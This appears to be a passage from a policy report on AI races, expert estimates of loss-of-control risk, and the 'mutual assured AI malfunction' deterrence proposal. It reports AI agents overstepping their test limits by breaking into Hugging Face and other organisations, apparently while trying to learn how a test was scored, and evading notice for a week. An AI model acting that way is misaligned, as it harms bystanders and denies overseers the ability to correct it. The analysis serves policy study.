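Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. AI might help companies defend themselves against theft, and better algorithms might let a leader extend its lead. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to and, like Tegmark, that racing invites the other side to race. Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

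### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that players weigh their payoffs correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Han had received funding from the Future of Life Institute.

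Each player represented a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

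Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent risk and 55.8 per cent at 60 per cent. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64.0 per cent. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a government will hold back once it hears that the risk is greater than it thought.

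The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round. People would behave this way in a trust dilemma, but they could also simply be imitating their opponents.

The evidence for the claim in the title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that ignored how race position and earlier choices interact, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause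 and effect.

The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the rival too. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a competitor than of how states would respond to a shared danger.

### What the models leave out

The players in most of these models are states, but in the United States private companies develop the most advanced AI. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, while its shareholders bear only a small part of the harm from any failure that the country survives. The government might therefore have good reason to pause even if its companies were still in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and it would then need to restrain them by law. Roussel and colleagues expect that a model with more than two players would leave less room for a moratorium.

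Companies and states also earn money from each improvement on the way to superintelligence. A model with a single prize at the end leaves out this income, but according to Roussel and colleagues, a 2026 model from the RAND Corporation includes it.

A government is also made up of people with competing interests. Roussel and colleagues mention the American system of two parties and a presidential election every four years, which rewards decisions that bring quick benefits. A pause would have visible downsides before the next election, and nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented.

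States can also act more than once and choose from more than two options. They can watch each other for years and change course, or continue with more safety work instead of stopping. Roussel and colleagues suspect that this middle course would be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not modelled it. Their model also ends the race when one state succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a second superintelligence, which could escape control too.

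The model also gives both states the same value of C and assumes that they know it. In the earlier example, if the United States set C at 3 and China set it at 1, China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would then race too, although it would have paused if China had. Even if both set C at 3, each might believe that the other had set it at 1, and they would end up in a race that neither wanted.

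## How strong is the evidence that a builder would lose control?

In all these models, the case for restraint depends on how likely a builder is to lose control and how badly its own country would then suffer. The evidence on likelihood is mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely. Real incidents from 2026 bear on the harm to the builder's own country, but they involved systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

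### What the surveys measure

The best-known survey of AI researchers is run by the research group AI Impacts, which collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI research venues. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 people's answers. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

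The question covers more than loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for a Harvard audience, quotes the 2023 version, in which respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent might be thinking of a dictator who uses obedient machines to rule forever. The question also has no time limit.

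The answers depend heavily on who gives them. At the Harvard event, whose audience had chosen to come, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried or interested. The survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

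Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers could name any worry. Only 3 per cent said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can see a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about something more likely. In the AI Impacts survey too, more respondents were concerned about false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent).

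Two other groups asked about more specific events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results from a panel of experts whose predictions the institute tracks over time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The answers look contradictory until one compares the events:

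| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, under business as usual |

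A loss of $100 billion is roughly what one severe hurricane costs, whereas a tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people. Disempowerment might not kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute also put a similar question to four leading AI models. Their median forecast for 2050 was 6 per cent, with individual forecasts from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a newer poll with only 103 respondents. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. But respondents could call this plausible and still think it unlikely.

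None of these surveys estimates how much more likely a state would be to lose control if it raced than if it paused, which is what a state deciding whether to race needs to know. The AI Impacts question covers every future, including those in which governments regulate AI strictly or nobody builds a superintelligence. The risk to a state that does race to build one could therefore be well above 10 per cent even if the overall risk is lower, so an official cannot simply put the AI Impacts median into Katzke and Futerman's example. The 272 experts did compare two futures, and they put only five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent in the one with pragmatic safety measures, but they did not compare racing with pausing.

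### Warnings from developers

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, backed him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Hubinger qualified this by saying that "the risk from present models is low" (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

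*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no figure, but he addressed loss of control directly. He saw a "meaningful risk" that it would happen in the very near term and be irreversible, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

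Cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times suspect that the biggest companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. That does not fit Coxon well, since he resigned and accused both companies of recklessness. The developers are probably sincere, and some of them have seen systems that the public has not. But they could still be wrong, and estimates that run from 10 to 70 per cent cannot all be right. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

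Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and co-wrote the paper that proposed MAIM, published a warning on November 22, 2026, against surrendering control to AI. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* sets out his reasoning. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years. Wang argues that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so models will soon automate it and improve themselves. He finds it "hard to imagine" people controlling a system 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field, or "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

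Some evidence supports the part of Wang's argument about capability. The Free Press Journal cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. But unlike a proof, which a mathematician can check on paper, AI research needs experiments that take time and computing power, and Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. He supports the claim about control only by saying that he cannot imagine how people would keep it. He does not say that they will lose it, because he thinks companies can still avoid unconstrained self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained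 that the essay contains no promise that Meta will slow down or stop.

### Reasons for doubt

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the present race will lead to superintelligence. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world and so cannot plan well in it. If he is right, a government racing with today's methods will waste money rather than lose control. But LeCun expects other designs to succeed eventually, and someone would then have to work out how to control them.

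Other sceptics doubt that a superintelligence could cause the harm people fear. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI that tried to make a deadly virus would probably fail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even a catastrophe that killed billions and destroyed the world's institutions would not be extinction, so anyone predicting extinction must explain what would kill the survivors.

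These are good objections to a forecast of extinction, but they are less reassuring to a defence ministry, because a state can collapse without all its citizens dying. A system that shut down the power grid and disrupted military communications would threaten its builder without making a virus.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to the predictions themselves, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that these probabilities are guesses, while most forecasts that officials use come from a tested method. It adds that a democratic government should not impose burdensome policies on citizens without reasons it can explain to them. Harford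 (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to check a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, is not much use when the forecast is that everyone will die.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the 10 per cent figure is not a measurement, but neither is the forecasting panel's 2 per cent. An official who rejects the high estimates for this reason should not rely on the low ones. The case for racing also depends on an untested forecast that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Harford suggests a partial solution, which is to forecast smaller disasters and see how many happen.

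### Who suffered in 2026

Some small disasters have already happened. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers running the test did not know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that the agents took data from Hugging Face and from Modal Labs, another New York company. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American AI tools, the tools' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

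According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on July 11–13. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had probably carried it out until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and then moved to contain them. For about a week, OpenAI could not have corrected the agents because it did not know what they had done. This was a serious failure of supervision, but not loss of control as defined here, because the agents did not prevent OpenAI from stopping them. METR, an independent research organisation that investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, the theft was a side effect of pursuing a trivial goal, which is how Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence might do harm.

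At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites. Agents running on an American developer's model reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

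Control of present systems therefore fails in practice, and the failure sometimes harms the builder's own country. A government cannot assume that the harm from its own laboratories will fall on a rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to avoid an American company. American companies run much of the infrastructure that AI developers use, so an agent that strays from its task will often reach an American target first.

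But stolen data does not threaten the survival of a state, and an agent that breaks into a company is far less capable than one that could defeat an army. Optimists also argue that people fix such problems as they appear. OpenAI promised to monitor its agents more closely and paused some of its training. Fixing problems this way can work while the failures are small enough to survive and someone notices them in time. Tegmark and the optimists disagree about whether it would work with a superintelligence. The incidents do not settle that question, but they fit Danzig's forecast of repeated, partial losses of control much better than Tegmark's forecast of a machine that overthrows the government.

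The Australian case also shows a limit of the own-security argument. Self-interest gives a builder state a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would reach everyone, as in the models of a race, where an uncontrolled superintelligence does the same damage, C, to both states. With a smaller failure, much of the damage may fall on a country that had no say in building the system. A builder that considers only its own security would ignore that damage and take more risks than other countries would like.

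## How would mutual assured AI malfunction work?

Other countries might not tolerate such risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it could succeed. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

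### Two outcomes, both bad for rivals

A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could use it to dominate its rivals, perhaps by cancelling out their nuclear deterrents. If the state loses control, it puts every country in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They expect even the builder's allies to be alarmed, since an uncontrolled system would threaten them too.

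The two outcomes leave out a superintelligence that its builder controls but that brings only a gradual advantage. Hendrycks addressed this possibility in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that anyone who expects superintelligence not to upset the military balance is betting that more intelligence would produce few breakthroughs in weapons, and he doubted that governments would make that bet. His examples, better submarine detection and better missile defence, are much the same as Aschenbrenner's. But MAIM depends less on these advances happening, because a rival might attack out of fear of a breakthrough that would never have come.

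Tegmark's argument that superintelligence threatens the state that builds it is weakest for an official who trusts the country's engineers to keep control. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) strengthens the argument because that official still has to worry about attacks from abroad. Confidence in the engineers' control may even make such attacks more likely. If the United States convinced China that it had solved the control problem, Chinese planners would worry less about an accident and more about American domination.

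For the builder, sabotage is a lesser danger than an uncontrolled superintelligence, which the country might not survive. The sabotage of a data centre would threaten the country's existence only if it led to a wider war. Katzke and Futerman had already named war as a barrier to winning the race. Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn that danger into a standing, predictable threat of action well short of war.

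### Why the builder's own caution is not enough

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. For example, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a company with about 200 researchers might run 100,000 copies of an AI as good as the best of them, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed.

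A recursion could bring both the domination and the loss of control that rivals fear, as could the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman describe. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that a recursion run at full speed would likely result in loss of control. Hendrycks was more cautious on the podcast, where he said that three of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, think developers might lose control.

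Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a government to hold back for fear of its own system. They think a state in a race may tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a 10 per cent risk looks acceptable to a state that sees a 20 per cent risk in holding back. MAIM is meant to change that calculation by adding the threat of sabotage by a rival. In the earlier models, a state that races while its rival pauses is certain, or at least more likely, to win. If the rival can sabotage the project, racing offers less of an advantage, and the state is less tempted to break a promise to pause.

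For similar reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies:

- A hands-off policy would leave companies free to start a recursion and to spread dangerous capabilities.
- A voluntary moratorium would leave each side suspecting the other of secret work. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt unless they could detect violations and stop them.
- An American monopoly, won through a new Manhattan Project, would provoke the attacks that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks also thought that by early 2025 China was too close behind for the United States to count on a large lead.

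Hendrycks did not expect the companies to restrain themselves either. He told Frazier and colleagues that competition largely determines what they do, whatever their leaders are like. His co-author Wang, who now works for one of the largest, sounds more hopeful. In the follow-up to his warning of November 2026, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Wang wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. If they did, rivals would have less to sabotage, but Hendrycks thought competition would defeat voluntary promises of this kind.

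### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps that a state could take against a rival's project, each more hostile than the one before:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the project while the saboteur stays hidden.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project and the facilities it relies on.
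4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks thinks spying would be easy, at least for China, and has described the United States as "basically an open book". Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that a state could hide a crash programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would also be feasible. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. They add that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A builder could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by using time and money it needed for the race. Hendrycks therefore expects the lower steps to be enough and has called physical strikes "pretty needless".

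The steps also let a rival communicate with the builder. A rival that slightly disrupts a project shows that it is watching, objects and could do worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if the builder responds by fortifying the project and refusing to talk, other states can take this as confirmation of hostile intent. But a government that has just been attacked might fortify its laboratories for purely defensive reasons, so the rival could misread the response.

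### Keeping the threat limited

Without agreed rules, states might attack too early, hit the wrong target or treat a minor disruption as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this.

States should tell one another in advance which activities they would disrupt and how they would escalate. The main red line is a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but they do not think a red line must be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with a somewhat ambiguous red line and clarify it through regular talks.

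Data centres should be far from cities. If one shares its power supply with a million people, an attack on the data centre may leave them without electricity, and their government will be under pressure to retaliate. Hendrycks compares this measure to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea that each side should aim its nuclear weapons at the other's military bases instead of its cities.

States should also be able to see into one another's projects. A data centre that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is running a recursion, and a rival that cannot tell the difference may attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that AI could help carry them out and that states could verify where chips are located. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowing more about rivals' projects can make a race more dangerous, but in its model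 a team that learned it was behind could only take more risks to catch up. Under MAIM, a state in that position could stop the leader instead.

The least intuitive proposal is that states should not protect their AI projects too well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, so each side felt safer when both stayed vulnerable. Similarly, a heavily fortified AI project might look like an attempt to reach superintelligence before anyone could interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

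Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. These treaties show that rivals can agree to remain exposed, but the United States left the missile treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither attacks. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely for the allusion and that the two situations differ in many ways. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel "pedagogical" and say that the case for MAIM depends on the features of AI itself.

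| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What states are meant to avoid** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| **What happens if one does it** | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| **What must stay vulnerable** | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| **Whether the victim must know who attacked** | Yes, in order to retaliate | No |
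| **How long it should last** | Indefinitely | Some years |

The most important difference between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is that MAIM works mainly by preventing a rival's AI project from succeeding, rather than by punishing an attack. The saboteur does not need to survive an attack or prove who was responsible for one, and it can remain anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was also meant to stop a weapon before it existed.

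But to prevent a threat under MAIM, a state has to judge what an unfinished AI project will turn into. That is harder than telling whether a warhead has exploded on its territory, which a nuclear power can usually do. This is one of Wildeford's main objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where he points out that MAD has the clear red line of a nuclear attack.

Under the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM would exist alongside MAD. Nuclear weapons would still deter nuclear attacks, and MAIM would deter the development of a technology that might make those weapons useless. An American official who values the nuclear deterrent has a reason to accept MAIM, as long as it also restrains China and Russia.

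MAIM is also meant to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will last long enough for states to agree on something better, and they end with the possibility of a slow recursion supervised by several countries. Hendrycks thinks other states might accept this if they had a clear share of the benefits. Slower progress would give engineers more time to notice problems, but they would still have to work out how to control the result. Once its rivals had agreed to the project, the builder would have much less reason to fear sabotage, but the danger from the system would remain.

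### Competing without racing

Besides deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other groups that a threat of sabotage would not deter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, governments would track advanced chips and guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as they guard classified intelligence. Developers would add safeguards to stop people from misusing AI, for instance to design biological weapons. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on nonproliferation, because neither gains from giving terrorists such weapons.

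The advice not to protect AI projects too well has a drawback, because a spy who can watch a project may also be able to steal the model. Hendrycks accepts that American laboratories will remain open to Chinese spies, partly because securing them against a superpower would take years and mean losing much of their workforce. Security strong enough to keep out terrorists but too weak to keep out China would reassure China but also help it catch up.

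The remaining part is competitiveness, for which Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to adopt AI in their armed forces, make more of their own chips and write clear laws for AI agents. On the podcast, Hendrycks said many forecasters saw at least a 20 per cent chance of China invading Taiwan within the decade, which would cut the United States off from most of its advanced AI chips.

Hendrycks argues that a country can deter a race to superintelligence and still compete with other states over robots, chips and drones. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after both had nuclear weapons, but that neither was by then trying to gain a nuclear monopoly over the other.

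A state can compete in ordinary uses of AI without racing to superintelligence, but other states have to be able to tell the difference, which is difficult in the case of chips. The chips that run a country's hospitals and factories could also run AI systems that develop more capable AI, so a state with more chips could reach superintelligence sooner if it changed its mind. Civilian uranium enrichment raises the same problem, because it shortens the time a country would need to build a bomb. A competitive country therefore needs inspections more than a weak one does if it wants to avoid alarming its rivals.

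A red line at recursion helps when an official approves each improvement in AI on its merits without ever deciding to race. *The Manhattan Trap* does not argue against these separate decisions, whereas MAIM sets a point beyond which the next improvement is no longer ordinary. But the official would have to notice when researchers stopped directing their AI systems and only watched them work.

### A prediction and a recommendation

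Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default", meaning that states already have reasons to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone endorses the idea. In an appendix, they say they are suggesting ways to build a stable deterrence regime, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

That answer already includes a recommendation, and Hendrycks has made others. He told Frazier and colleagues that it would make sense for the United States to make its threat more credible by getting better at spying on foreign projects and developing cyberattacks against them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* called the strategy "not a theoretical exercise" and told policymakers to put it into action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also treats MAIM as a proposal,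 under which states would limit AI development at home and threaten sabotage to make their rivals do the same.

MAIM is therefore partly a prediction that states will threaten or sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence. It is also a recommendation that states prepare for this openly, with red lines, inspections and remote data centres, so that the threats prevent a race without starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same distinction when they write about turning a "default regime of unstructured preemption" into something more stable.

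The prediction may not come true. In March 2025, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China already thought this way. He expected governments to adopt this view as AI improved. Until they do, the incentive to sabotage is only theoretical, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack a project to build it.

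A government could also accept the prediction of sabotage but not the recommendation. It might prepare to sabotage its rivals and move its own project where they could neither see nor reach it. This would be easier to start than negotiating inspections, and it would produce the hidden, fortified race that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to avoid.

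## Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja want open threats of sabotage to prevent that hidden race. David Abecassis of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested MAIM against a checklist that draws on *Understanding Deterrence*, a work by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr. For superintelligence, the checklist comes down to these conditions:

- A state cannot build superintelligence without crossing a red line that both sides understand.
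- Rivals can tell when a state has crossed it.
- Rivals have the means to respond and the will to do so.
- The response would cost the builder more than it hopes to gain, and the builder's leaders take such costs into account.

Deterrence also requires assuring a state that its rivals won't sabotage it if it holds back. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by stopping.

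### Where the line would be

The main red line under MAIM is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is the last point at which anyone could react. Companies already use AI to write software for ordinary reasons, and it is a short step from there to AI that writes its successor. If a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might learn of it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years. Nobody has run a full recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

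Even slow recursive self-improvement might have no visible beginning. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, calls this "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a fight. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If AI's share of that work keeps rising smoothly, a rival may never be able to point to a day when a laboratory crossed the line. If the line were instead drawn at a dangerous capability, a company might cross it unintentionally, because training a better programmer also produces a better AI researcher, and developers cannot reliably predict how capable a new model will be.

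Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. They point out that much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which tries to spell everything out, is especially fragile. But courts settle what "reasonable" means, and no court could settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing about a recursion. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has a better example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Vague threats can evidently restrain a state probing for small gains, but MAIM has to restrain one that thinks it is close to overpowering everybody.

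Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at things rivals can monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would reduce the danger, but states would also lose some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept earlier red lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, so the disagreement is partly about how much ordinary progress to give up for a wider safety margin.

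### What a rival could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. A new algorithm may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph it. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to build than American frontier models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. But R1 only caught up with American models, so it is better evidence that intelligence agencies miss advances than that a state could reach superintelligence undetected.

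The agencies would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, and either government might spread false information about its progress.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that superintelligence is near. Because missing a real bid could be fatal, a frightened government would lean towards attacking. Its rival would know this and have a reason to attack first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller also warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

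Hendrycks and Khoja agree that premature attacks are a danger but deny that MAIM creates it. They argue that any race to superintelligence would leave states frightened and poorly informed, and that MAIM would at least add talks, red lines and inspections. That is a fair reply if the inspections exist. Abecassis considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and let verification develop out of the standoff. The early years, when each side had threats but few inspections, would then be the most dangerous.

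AI agents that escape supervision could cause false alarms too. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for American sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that it might be impossible to tell who was behind an attack by autonomous AI. Sabotage can succeed without the victim knowing who was responsible, but a victim that guesses wrong may retaliate against an innocent country.

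### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts it. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on machinery, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. AI hardware may vary more than those centrifuges did and belong to several operators, who could turn off the power before an attack spread. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

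Mazarr makes a similar objection to physical attacks. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a saboteur would need to hit everything, because a project still relies on a few very large data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Who is right depends on how widely developers spread their computing, which could change.

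Delaney lists harsher measures, including frequent assassinations of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country. The pulse might set AI back by years. It would also black out hospitals and cities, and an American president would probably not see it as a limited attack on a data centre.

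A delay could still be useful, since MAIM's supporters hope to gain some years rather than to stop superintelligence for good. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, his review of the original paper, Zvi Mowshowitz questions how much a few months would help. He expects sabotage by people to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors. A rival could attack repeatedly, but the builder would learn from each attack what it needed to protect.

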